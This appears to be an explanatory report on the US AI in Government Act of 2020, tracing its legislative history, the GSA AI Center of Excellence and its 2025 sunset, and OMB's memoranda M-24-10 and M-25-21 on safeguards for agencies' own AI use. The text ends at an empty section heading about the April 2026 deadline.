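# The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the GSA AI Center of Excellence

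## What does the AI in Government Act require, and how did it become law?

The AI in Government Act of 2020 is a United States federal law on how government agencies adopt and use artificial intelligence (AI). Congress passed it as Division U, Title I of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, the year-end spending bill that became law on 27 December 2020. The Act authorizes a program called the AI Center of Excellence (AI CoE) for five years, requires the White House budget office to write AI guidance for agencies and keep it current, and requires the government's personnel office to define AI jobs. It imposes no duties on private companies.

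The Act assigns most of the work to three executive offices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues binding management instructions to agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the AI CoE, provides buildings, purchasing and technology services to the rest of the government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules on federal hiring and job classification. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has no duties under the Act, but it later checked whether the other three had carried out theirs.

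Agencies were using AI well before there was a government-wide policy on it. In its report on an earlier version of the bill, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs said that more than 120 agencies were using some form of AI. It also cited a 2017 Deloitte estimate that automating routine tasks could free up to 1.2 billion hours of staff time and save up to $41.1 billion a year. The committee was worried about biased systems, decisions that nobody could explain, and a shortage of skilled staff. The government had no official count of its AI workforce.

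President Trump had already issued Executive Order 13859 in February 2019, which dealt with AI research, workforce training and technical standards. Michael Cloud, the Texas Republican who managed the House debate for his party, said that the order had stopped short of "the necessary accountability or governing policies" for agencies that use AI (Congressional Record, *AI in Government Act of 2020*, 2020). Executive Order 13960 filled part of that gap in early December 2020, about three weeks before the Act became law. It set principles for trustworthy AI in government and required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. The inventory requirement is separate from the Act.

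Still, a statute is more durable than the two orders. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) defines an executive order as a directive from the president to executive branch officials to take or stop some action. The next president can revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, number 14110 of October 2023, less than fifteen months after it was issued, and AGORA's archive entry for it, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, is now labeled "defunct". A new administration can also have OMB withdraw or rewrite an OMB memorandum, which is a numbered instruction to agency heads. Only Congress can repeal or amend a statute, so a president can change what is in OMB's AI memorandum but cannot remove the legal duty to have one.

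### From a policy lab to a center of excellence

Senators Brian Schatz, Cory Gardner, Rob Portman and Kamala Harris, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the first version on 26 September 2018 as S. 3502. It would have created an Emerging Technology Policy Lab at GSA. The Niskanen Center (2018), a Washington think tank that welcomed the bill, described two goals for the lab: to promote new technology within the government, and to make the government more coherent and competent in using and regulating it. The second goal was broader than anything that became law, because regulating emerging technology also affects private companies. The law firm Akin Gump (2018) also highlighted the bill's provisions for an advisory board and a strategy for federal investment in AI. Endorsers included the chipmaker Intel and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, according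 to the R Street Institute's *Schatz, Gardner Introduce Legislation To Improve Federal Government's Use Of Artificial Intelligence*.

S. 3502 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. The same four senators, joined by Gary Peters of Michigan, introduced a new version, S. 1363, on 8 May 2019. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, introduced H.R. 2575 in the House on the same day. The 2019 legislation replaced the policy lab with an AI Center of Excellence and dropped the rulemaking goal. GSA set up a center of that name in October 2019, before Congress had passed the legislation, and the Senate committee described this as a response to the bill. The legislation would now write an existing program into law.

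### The committee's rewrite

The Senate committee took up S. 1363 on 6 November 2019. Portman and Peters offered a substitute that replaced the bill's entire text, and the committee adopted it by voice vote. The U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020) prints both the struck text and the new text.

Most of what the two senators cut concerned outside scrutiny. The struck text would have created a 17-member advisory board, chaired by the OMB director, with seats for industry, universities, and civil liberties, privacy and civil rights groups. It also would have required the center to study the legal and ethical effects of government AI. Each agency would have had to review its AI uses, take public comments and hold hearings while drafting a "Governance Plan", update the plan every year, and publish it in machine-readable form. GSA would have run a central website linking to all of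 the plans. The substitute required an agency that used AI or expected to use it only to send OMB a plan and post it on its own site. It also replaced GSA's annual written report to Congress with an annual briefing for two committees.

The substitute mostly added deadlines. The struck text set no date for OMB's memorandum, while the substitute required it within 270 days, with a draft for public comment at 180 days and updates every two years for ten years. OPM's tasks grew from two to four, and its deadline from 180 days to a year. Besides defining AI skills and a job category, it would now have to count the government's AI staff and forecast how many each agency would need. The center would also advise the White House on policy and last ten years instead of five. The bill was now weaker for anyone hoping to take part from outside government, but more enforceable, if only in the sense that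 people could tell when OMB was late.

The committee's written report, number 116-225, followed on 1 June 2020. It is an unreliable guide to the bill's text because it describes an online repository of agency plans at GSA, which Portman and Peters had removed from the bill seven months earlier. The report also includes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the bill would cost around $2 million a year, for four or five new employees and about $1 million to run a website.

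### House passage and the year-end law

The House passed H.R. 2575 by voice vote on 14 September 2020, under a fast-track procedure that limits debate to forty minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. No member spoke against it. The wording had changed again by then. The version the House passed, the U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), matches the enacted law except for its section numbers.

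House drafters scaled back the center by making it a "program" rather than an "office", restoring its five-year lifespan, and dropping the annual briefing to Congress. They deleted its role in helping agencies with procurement, though it could still advise on acquisition. They also removed the power to hire temporary staff and told GSA to rely as far as practicable on its own employees and staff lent by other agencies.

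The House text, by contrast, was stricter than the Senate's on agencies and OMB. Every agency now had to respond to the OMB memorandum and to each update, even if only to declare in writing that it had no AI and expected none. OMB had to specify which officials are responsible for AI, cover policies for identifying the data that trains AI systems, and supply a template for the plans. The Senate committee had cut the template from the original S. 1363.

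The Senate never voted on either bill by itself. The last recorded action on both was placement on the Senate calendar, according to LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019) and LegiScan's *US HB2575* (2019). Congressional leaders instead put the House text into the year-end package of government funding and coronavirus relief. The definitions still open with the words "In this Act", which would now mean the whole spending law, and the editors of the U.S. Code's *Title 40* have added a note that Congress probably meant "this title".

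### Duties and deadlines

The table lists the duties in the enacted text, which AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) reproduces in full. Fixed deadlines are counted from 27 December 2020.

| Section | Who must act | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | GSA | Run the AI CoE, which convenes experts, publishes information on agency projects, and advises agencies and the White House | No start date; the section expires after 5 years, on 27 December 2025 |
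| 105(b) | OPM | Send two congressional committees a plan and timeline for its work on AI jobs | 120 days: 26 April 2021 |
| 104(b) | OMB | Publish a draft of its AI memorandum for public comment | 180 days: 25 June 2021 |
| 104(a) | OMB | Issue the memorandum to agency heads, covering policy on buying and using AI, barriers to adoption, discrimination and bias, and a template for agency plans | 270 days: 23 September 2021 |
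| 105(a) | OPM | Identify AI skills; create an AI job series or update an existing one; estimate each agency's AI staff; forecast its needs 2 and 5 years ahead | 18 months: 27 June 2022 |
| 104(c) | Head of each agency | Send OMB, and post online, a plan to achieve consistency with the memorandum or a written statement that the agency neither uses nor expects to use AI | 180 days after the memorandum and after each update |
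| 104(d) | OMB | Update the memorandum | Within 2 years of issuing it, then every 2 years for 10 years |

The last two deadlines have no calendar date because they depend on when OMB issues its memorandum. If OMB had issued it on its own deadline, the first agency plans would have been due on 22 March 2022. For each month OMB was late, the agencies' legal deadline moved a month later. The ten-year period for updates also starts from the memorandum rather than from the Act.

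The expiry date applies only to section 103, not to sections 104 and 105. OMB's duty to update its guidance and the agencies' duty to respond to it therefore continue after the legal basis for the center that was supposed to advise them expires.

### Whom and what the Act covers

Two borrowed definitions in section 102 set the scope of these duties. "Agency" has the meaning given in the federal paperwork law, section 3502 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. According to the Social Security Administration's *Title 44 United States Code*, the term includes executive and military departments, government corporations, the Executive Office of the President and "any independent regulatory agency". It excludes GAO, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including some defense laboratories.

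The inclusion of independent regulators matters because Congress designs agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission to have some independence from the president. Covering them by statute avoids the dispute over how far a president may direct them by order. The Act also has no exemption for intelligence agencies, whereas the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law that builds on it, excludes them.

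For "artificial intelligence", Congress pointed to section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. That section has five descriptions, the last four of which appear in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*:

1. a system that performs tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from data;
2. a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action;
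3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals.

This definition is broad. The fourth description could cover a fairly ordinary statistical model, depending on what counts as a cognitive task, and none of the five depends on how risky a system is or how much it affects anyone. An agency head who wants to file the statement of non-use has to be confident that nothing the agency runs or plans fits any of them. Congress was more careful in the 2022 law, which excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, from its definition of an "artificial intelligence system."

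On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the order left statutory definitions unchanged. The order takes its own definition from a statute other than the AI in Government Act (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that departments were using both terms.

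### What lawmakers said they were passing

Supporters described the bill as somewhat stronger than it was. McNerney told the House that agencies would have to write governance plans that "must address privacy and civil liberties considerations", but Section 104(c) requires only a plan to achieve consistency with OMB's memorandum. The Act covers civil liberties indirectly, because OMB must recommend ways to remove barriers to AI "while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security". The word "privacy" appears nowhere in the Act. It was in the matching passage of the Senate committee's text, but House drafters removed it. None of the three members who spoke in the debate explained the deletion, and two of them, McNerney and the House committee's chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, spoke as if privacy were one of the bill's concerns.

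The Act's omission of privacy did not stop OMB from including it in the memorandum or agencies from protecting it, but a later OMB could leave it out without breaching the Act. Congress partly fixed this in the 2022 law, which directs OMB to consider the views of the Federal Privacy Council and outside privacy experts when it develops the same guidance.

McNerney also said that the bill would attract talent "by establishing a new occupational series for AI experts". An occupational series is a numbered class of federal jobs, such as 0810 for civil engineers, that agencies use for hiring and pay. Section 105 lets OPM either establish a series or update an existing one, so OPM could comply without creating one. His third claim, that the center would provide "a pool of AI experts", fairly described the aim. But the House had just removed the center's power to hire temporary staff, so GSA had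 to assemble that pool mainly from existing government employees, plus any outside fellows it chose to appoint.

Cloud claimed that the bill "ensures proper oversight" of government AI. Publishing the plans partly supports his claim, because anyone can read them and complain. But no one has to approve a plan or check that the agency followed it.

The Act also contains no appropriation of its own, although it is part of a spending law. GSA must provide the center's "necessary staff, resources, and administrative support" from its existing budget, and OMB, OPM and the agencies must likewise fund their new work from theirs. The Data Coalition, an advocacy group that had endorsed the bill, welcomed its passage in *Bipartisan Spending Deal Includes Evidence Act Resources, Policies to Build AI Expertise*, but complained that overall funding for the government's data work fell far short of the need.

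The Act also sets no penalty for missing any date in the table, and it does not require anyone to notify Congress of a missed deadline. With the center's annual briefing gone, the only document the Act requires anyone to send to Congress is OPM's plan of April 2021.

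## What did the GSA AI Center of Excellence do, and what happened when its authority expired?

GSA's AI center was about fourteen months old when the Act became law. It was part of a larger GSA program, the IT Modernization Centers of Excellence, which worked as an in-house consultancy that other agencies could hire.

### A consultancy inside the government

The White House's Office of American Innovation conceived the larger program, and GSA launched it on 24 October 2017 within its Technology Transformation Services (TTS). McLean (2018) described the plan admiringly in *Centers of Excellence Drive Government-Wide Modernization*, written while he was a White House Fellow. Earlier teams had updated government technology one website or system at a time. GSA would instead send specialists into a single department to overhaul all of its IT with the department's staff, then do the same elsewhere.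 The program began with five centers, for cloud computing, call centers, customer experience, data analytics and infrastructure.

The client agency paid for all of this by reimbursing GSA for GSA staff time and for any contracts GSA awarded on the agency's behalf. McLean thought this held the centers accountable, because a dissatisfied client could stop using them. The Department of Agriculture was the first client, with a six-month assessment that started in April 2018 and a second phase to carry out the resulting plan.

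GSA added AI in autumn 2019. On 25 September GSA (2019) announced a project with the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office in charge of speeding up military use of AI, and said it was planning its own AI center. GSA linked the plan to the administration's national AI strategy, but the Senate committee later credited the pending bill. Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities* (2019) also pointed to a practical motive, describing "a partnership of convenience" in which JAIC needed technical help and GSA wanted to set up an AI center.

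### Two laws in one month

Congress gave GSA's centers two separate legal bases in December 2020: the *Information Technology Modernization Centers of Excellence Program Act* (Public Law 116-194), which covers the larger program, and section 103 of the AI in Government Act.

| | Public Law 116-194 | Section 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | 3 December 2020 | 27 December 2020 |
| Covers | The whole Centers of Excellence program | The AI CoE |
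| Work on AI | Optional: one of six suggested focus areas | Mandatory |
| Funding | Client agencies reimburse GSA | GSA supplies staff and resources |
| Reports to Congress | Every year | None |
| Expires | 3 December 2027 | 27 December 2025 |

The funding differed because a consulting project has a client who can pay for it, but a public website or a meeting of experts does not. Most of the work Section 103 called for had no such client.

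### What section 103 required

According to the text in AGORA, the center had to facilitate the adoption of AI in the federal government and "improve cohesion and competency" in its use. Both aims were meant to benefit the public and increase productivity and efficiency.

The Act gave the center seven duties, including regularly convening people from agencies, industry, federal laboratories, nonprofits and universities to discuss developments in AI. The center also had to collect information on agencies' AI programs and pilots and publish it on a public website. It had to consult agencies that fund AI work or write standards for it, among them the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

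The center's other four duties were to give advice and assistance. It would advise GSA's Administrator, OMB and individual agencies on buying and using AI, and help agencies apply federal data policies to it. It would also advise OMB on policy for agencies' use of AI, and advise the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy on research and national investment.

The center had no power over other agencies. It could not approve or stop their projects, and they did not have to seek or follow its advice.

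GSA was supposed to staff the center mainly with existing government employees, including people at its other centers. Agencies could lend employees free or charge GSA for them, and fellows could come from universities, think tanks, nonprofits and industry. This kept staffing costs low, but the center depended on people with other jobs to return to.

### One project from start to finish

The work with JAIC is the best-documented project, and nearly all of it took place before the Act. It began with a "discovery sprint", a short assessment of JAIC's strategy, purchasing and technology, including a platform for developing AI. GSA (2020) reported that data had become a central concern by March 2020.

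The partners announced their results in October 2020. According to GSA (2020), the team had helped JAIC hire a lead contractor to develop AI for military decision-makers, and in four months JAIC had awarded more than $40 million in task orders (orders for specific work under a contract). The team had also written data management procedures and supported a new consortium on AI for disaster response. JAIC now had a cloud platform, the Joint Common Foundation, where military developers were to share data and tools and test their systems, but its development and testing environments were still unfinished. The partnership ended during fiscal year 2021.

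These are the partners' own claims, and they mostly describe preparation for using AI. The $40 million is money committed to contractors, not savings, and the announcement contains no evidence that any of the resulting systems worked well. It is also hard to say how much the AI center itself contributed, because GSA credited the larger Centers of Excellence program and FEDSIM, a separate GSA purchasing unit.

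One product of the project, an "AI Capability Maturity Model", probably did spread beyond the Pentagon. The day after the October announcement, the AI center published a post on how it measured agencies' readiness for AI. GSA later offered a model of the same name to all agencies and credited the AI center with developing it. Agencies use it to compare their organization and operations with a set of milestones and decide where to invest next. GSA had said at the outset that it wanted to reuse what it learned at JAIC elsewhere in government.

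The civilian projects were more modest. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Labor hired the AI center to automate parts of its purchasing and hoped to extend the tools to the rest of the department. The Department of Veterans Affairs worked with the larger program to set up its own automation team. Both projects used robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive clerical steps. In its simplest form, it follows rules a person has written, so it may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

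GSA (2022) said that the larger program had grown to support more than 15 agencies since October 2020, but not how many wanted help with AI. Several clearly wanted help with something else. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, was creating an office of digital transformation.

### The guide, the community and the contests

The center's main publication was the *AI Guide for Government*. GSA's *Artificial intelligence guidance and resources* describes it as a resource to help government decision-makers invest in AI and build the skills to use it. The guide explains basic terms, ways to organize an agency's AI work and principles for responsible use. An August 2023 printout of the guide is 97 pages long. GSA called it a "living" guide and meant to keep revising it.

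Most of the convening happened through the AI Community of Practice, a network for government employees that a different part of GSA had started. Babitch (2019) announced it in November 2019 in *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice* and ran it from the TTS Solutions division, with the federal Chief Information Officer as a co-sponsor. By 2023 the Centers of Excellence program sponsored it. GSA's *Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2023* dates the community to 2020 and credits the Act with creating it, which cannot be right because the community first met more than a year before the Act passed.

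Still, the community did much of what section 103 called for. In fiscal year 2023, its membership rose from 1,219 to 2,895, and it held 27 government-wide events. Its working groups published a toolkit on AI governance. Its best-attended offering was a series of six training sessions that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI taught to 4,842 federal employees in September 2023. GSA reported that 83% of attendees were satisfied, which doesn't measure what they learned. The training also helped carry out the AI Training Act of 2022, which requires OMB to provide AI training for federal staff.

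According to the latest version of GSA's *Community of Practice* page, the network had more than 12,000 members from over 100 federal, state and local agencies. It held 13 government-wide events in fiscal year 2024, about half as many as the year before, but GSA turned that year's training into online courses. Membership is open only to people with government or military email addresses, including some contractors. The group is therefore narrower than the mix of industry, universities and nonprofits that Congress had in mind, although outsiders have taught and spoken at its events.

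The AI center also held contests for companies with AI products that agencies might use. It announced the first "Applied AI Challenge" in April 2022, and two more followed in 2023. The health care contest drew 53 entries, and one winner was a system for predicting behavioral emergencies in hospitals. The contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, drew 88 entries. GSA counted entries and attendees but did not state in its annual report whether any agency bought a winning product.

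There is less public evidence that the center carried out its other duties. Its page on GSA's work, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists consulting services and six posts. None of the posts appeared in the first fifteen months after the Act passed, and the latest is from September 2023. The page has no collection of agencies' AI projects and no account of advice to OMB or the science office. Policy advice within the government often stays private, so its absence proves little. But if GSA carried out its duty to publish information about agencies' projects, the results should be public.

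Other parts of GSA also worked on AI, so not all of the agency's AI work should be credited to the center. In April 2024, GSA released a guide to buying generative AI as one of the actions under President Biden's 2023 executive order (GSA, 2024).

### The sunset

The centers survived a round of cuts in the last year of section 103. In March 2025 the director of TTS, Thomas Shedd, told staff that the organization would shrink by at least half and keep only work that was critical or required by law. The Centers of Excellence were on his list of programs to keep, according to FedScoop's *GSA to reduce tech services arm by 50%, eliminate non-statutory work*, although he warned that surviving teams could still lose people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that September, still listed the AI center among GSA's current obligations.

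Section 103 was due to expire on 27 December 2025, and Congress does not appear to have extended it. The obvious place for an extension was the annual defense authorization act, which often includes AI legislation. The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). None of the AI provisions summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) extends the center's authority. That summary is selective, so it does not completely rule out an extension elsewhere in the act.

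Later bills show no sign of reviving the center either. Representatives Lieu and Obernolte introduced H.R. 8516 in April 2026 to address agency AI officers and a council of chief AI officers. The table of contents of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has no heading for GSA's center. Congress was still negotiating the 2027 defense act in July, when *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) listed autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' capabilities among the AI topics in the drafts.

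The lapse ended GSA's obligation to run the center but did not forbid GSA from running one. GSA had done so before the Act, and Public Law 116-194 lets it offer paid help with AI until December 2027. The Administrator can now legally close the center or leave it without staff. OMB has also lost a guaranteed source of advice. Section 104 requires OMB to consult GSA's Administrator on its AI memorandum but does not repeat that requirement for the memorandum's updates.

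Neither GSA nor Congress seems to have stated publicly what the center's legal status is now or whether it still operates, and the evidence conflicts. GSA's *IT Modernization Centers of Excellence*, an undated page in the TTS staff handbook, was still online after the sunset and listed AI as one of six centers. But GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), a review of the agency's AI work that year published four days after the sunset, doesn't mention the center. The menus on GSA's *SI governance* ("super intelligence" governance) page, updated in October 2026, list the larger Centers of Excellence program but not the AI center. The center has probably faded as a distinct unit, and given how little it published after 2023, this may have begun well before its authority expired.

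### Who does the work now

The Community of Practice has continued since section 103 expired. GSA's *About the community*, updated in November 2026, describes a steering committee that meets at least monthly. All seven of its listed members come from federal agencies, whereas the 2023 committee included two university researchers.

Much of GSA's help with choosing AI now comes through USAi, a platform built by TTS engineers and GSA's internal technology office and launched in August 2025. Agencies can use it to compare AI models from different vendors side by side, at no up-front cost, before they decide what to buy. USAi followed GSAi, which a quarter of GSA's staff were using by April 2025, according to GSA (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, is helping to improve the testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation,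 which will supply evaluation tools and methods. GSA says the two agencies will write guidelines and checklists for others to use.

GovWin's *A Roundup of Recent Federal AI Activities* (2025) explains that GSA deals directly with suppliers under a purchasing strategy called OneGov. The AI center could advise an agency on what to buy, while under OneGov GSA itself negotiates.

In February 2026 Gregory Barbaccia, the federal Chief Information Officer at OMB, also became acting director of GSA's TTS, according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. One official therefore holds senior posts on both sides of the advisory relationship that section 103 had set out in law. This may make coordination easier, but only while he holds both jobs.

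USAi gives agencies access to AI models, which is more immediately useful than a guide or a monthly meeting. But GSA presents it as a way to carry out the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and a later administration could drop both. GSA does not appear to have replaced the duty to publish information about other agencies' AI projects, so the public depends more on what each agency discloses about itself.

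## How did OMB carry out its duty to guide agencies' use of AI?

On 28 March 2024, 917 days after the deadline, OMB issued the AI memorandum that section 104 requires. It replaced that memorandum a year later, under a new president, and the replacement is still in force.

### What the memorandum had to contain

Under section 104(a), which the U.S. Code reproduces, OMB's memorandum must do four things:

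1. inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage it;
2. recommend ways to remove barriers to AI without harming people's rights and liberties, the economy's security or the nation's;
3. identify best practices for finding and reducing discrimination, bias and unintended consequences, including policies for identifying the data that agencies' AI learns from and analyzes;
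4. provide a template for the agencies' plans.

The verbs in this list are mild, and none of them requires OMB to ban a use of AI or set a minimum safeguard. A few pages of advice might have been enough. Agencies must plan for consistency with the memorandum, so their plans will be undemanding if OMB's guidance is.

Congress added to OMB's duty in December 2022, when the memorandum was already fifteen months late. Section 7224(a) of the Advancing American AI Act requires OMB to consider, but not necessarily follow, several sources when it develops the guidance. These include recommendations by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the principles in Executive Order 13960, and input from GSA's Administrator, universities, industry and civil rights experts.

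### The missed deadline

OMB had already issued one memorandum on AI when the Act became law, M-21-06 of 17 November 2020. It did not meet the new duty because it dealt with how agencies should regulate AI developed and used outside the government, while Section 104 is about the government's own AI.

The Act required OMB to publish a draft for public comment by June 2021. OMB published it on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB issued the final memorandum on the 150th day, two and a half years after the Act's deadline for it. This timing suggests that the order did more than the Act to get the memorandum finished, although OMB's staff must have begun drafting before the president signed the order. OMB does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

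The draft appears to have received 208 submissions. The final version moved the deadline for agencies to put safeguards in place from 1 August to 1 December 2024.

### The first memorandum, M-24-10

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The memo required every agency to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days, a senior official to coordinate its AI work and manage the risks. At least 57 agencies had one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

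The memorandum's strictest rules applied to two categories of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI produces output that is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person or organization, such as a decision on a loan or a job. "Safety-impacting" AI can significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed 28 groups of purposes, such as controlling dams and screening tenants, and presumed that AI used for them fell into these categories.

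Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for AI in either category, including an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions and an independent evaluation. They had to follow six more for rights-impacting AI, such as checking whether it worked worse for some demographic groups and notifying people when it contributed to a decision against them.

From 1 December 2024, agencies had to stop using any AI that did not meet the required practices. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year for a particular use. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

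### The current memorandum, M-25-21

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. As Brookings pointed out, this did not undo what agencies had done under the order, so M-24-10 stayed in force. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum to fit his policy of promoting American dominance in AI. OMB's new director, Russell Vought, signed M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), on 3 April, ten days late.

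M-25-21 replaced the two categories with a single one, "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
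- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

OMB also listed fifteen groups of purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek entry, and hiring or firing federal employees. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

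1. Test it before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the AI must check the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor its performance and look for harm after deployment.
4. Train the people who operate it.
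5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Pilot projects are exempt if they are small, short, and certified by the Chief AI Officer. The agency must still let people opt in or out when possible and follow the seven practices where practicable. The grounds for waivers are the same as in M-24-10. Elements of the intelligence community do not have to follow the practices, but the Act still requires them to file a plan.

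Vought also kept two of Young's clarifications of the statutory definition of AI. A system can count as AI no matter how simple it is, but software that only follows rules written by people does not count. This exclusion probably covers some of the clerical automation that GSA's AI center helped other agencies set up.

The main deadlines ran from 3 April 2025:

| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
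|---|---|
| 60 days: 2 June 2025 | Name or keep a Chief AI Officer |
| 90 days: 2 July 2025 | Convene an AI governance board (large agencies only) |
| 180 days: 30 September 2025 | Post a compliance plan and, at most large agencies, an AI strategy |
| 270 days: 29 December 2025 | Update internal technology and privacy policies, and write a policy on generative AI |
| 365 days: 3 April 2026 | Document the seven practices for high-impact AI or stop using it |

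### Continuity or weaker protection?

Brookings concluded that OMB had chosen to reinforce the system it inherited from the Biden administration rather than dismantle it. There is good evidence for this, since OMB kept Chief AI Officers, governance boards, impact assessments, testing, monitoring and appeals. Brookings also credited M-25-21 with adding a requirement to disclose waivers publicly, but M-24-10 already had one.

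The differences are mostly in the details of who has to follow the practices and what the public learns:

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| When OMB presumes that a listed use needs safeguards | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI is a principal basis for a decision or action |
| Who can decide that a listed use does not need them | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
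| Minimum practices | 9, plus 6 for rights-impacting AI | 7 |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Required | Not among the seven practices |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under conditions |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The list of uses presumed to be high-impact also became shorter. FedScoop noticed that election integrity and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent were missing from the new examples. Detecting emotions, catching students who cheat and recommending who should have custody of a child were also dropped. Such a use can still be high-impact if it meets the general definition, but an agency no longer presumes that it does.

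An agency might use a model to flag suspected benefit fraud and stop payment on the claims with the highest scores. Both memoranda list fraud detection, so the agency would need safeguards under either. M-24-10 required the agency to test whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The agency also had to tell claimants when the AI had contributed to a decision against them. OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of such a decision. The agency did not have to let claimants opt out, because OMB exempted AI used solely against fraud.

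Under M-25-21, the agency must still test the model, assess its effects on civil rights and offer an appeal when appropriate. But it does not have to compare error rates between groups or tell claimants that AI was involved. Other laws may entitle claimants to notice that their payments have stopped, but a claimant who does not know about the model would struggle to argue that it was wrong.

If an investigator reviews every flagged claim before the agency stops a payment, the model still significantly influences the outcome because it determines whom the agency investigates. Under M-24-10, the model therefore needed safeguards unless the Chief AI Officer decided otherwise. Under M-25-21, an official can conclude that the investigator's work, rather than the score, is the principal basis for the decision, in which case none of the seven practices would apply.

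The Trump administration kept this exception from Young's definitions, which also used the words "principal basis", and made it easier to use. Under M-24-10, the Chief AI Officer had to report each such decision to OMB within 30 days. The main text of M-25-21 requires the officer to provide these decisions only if OMB asks, although a table at the end implies regular reporting. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision where the law allows.

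### How agencies have read "principal basis"

In August 2026 OPM advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. According to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

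Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicants. He told Alder that an AI summary or recommendation can greatly affect who gets a job, even if a person makes the final choice.

Vought's text partly supports both. One footnote says AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result. But the main text says AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a person sign off isn't enough to keep it out of that category. OPM accepted this and relied on the independence of the review. The practical weakness is that an official with hundreds of applications and an AI summary of each has a strong incentive to read only the summaries. M-24-10 required training to counter "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. M-25-21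 still requires training but doesn't mention automation bias.

The same argument has been important at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which uses AI in immigration enforcement. FedScoop reported that DHS, in its inventory, often applied the label "determined not high-impact" to uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Froude (2026) argued in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department relied on a fallacy when it cited human review to avoid the stricter rules.

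The critics are therefore right that protection is weaker, although most of the structure survived, as Brookings says. The seven practices are still demanding for an agency that applies them, but the larger problem is that an agency can easily decide they do not apply.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

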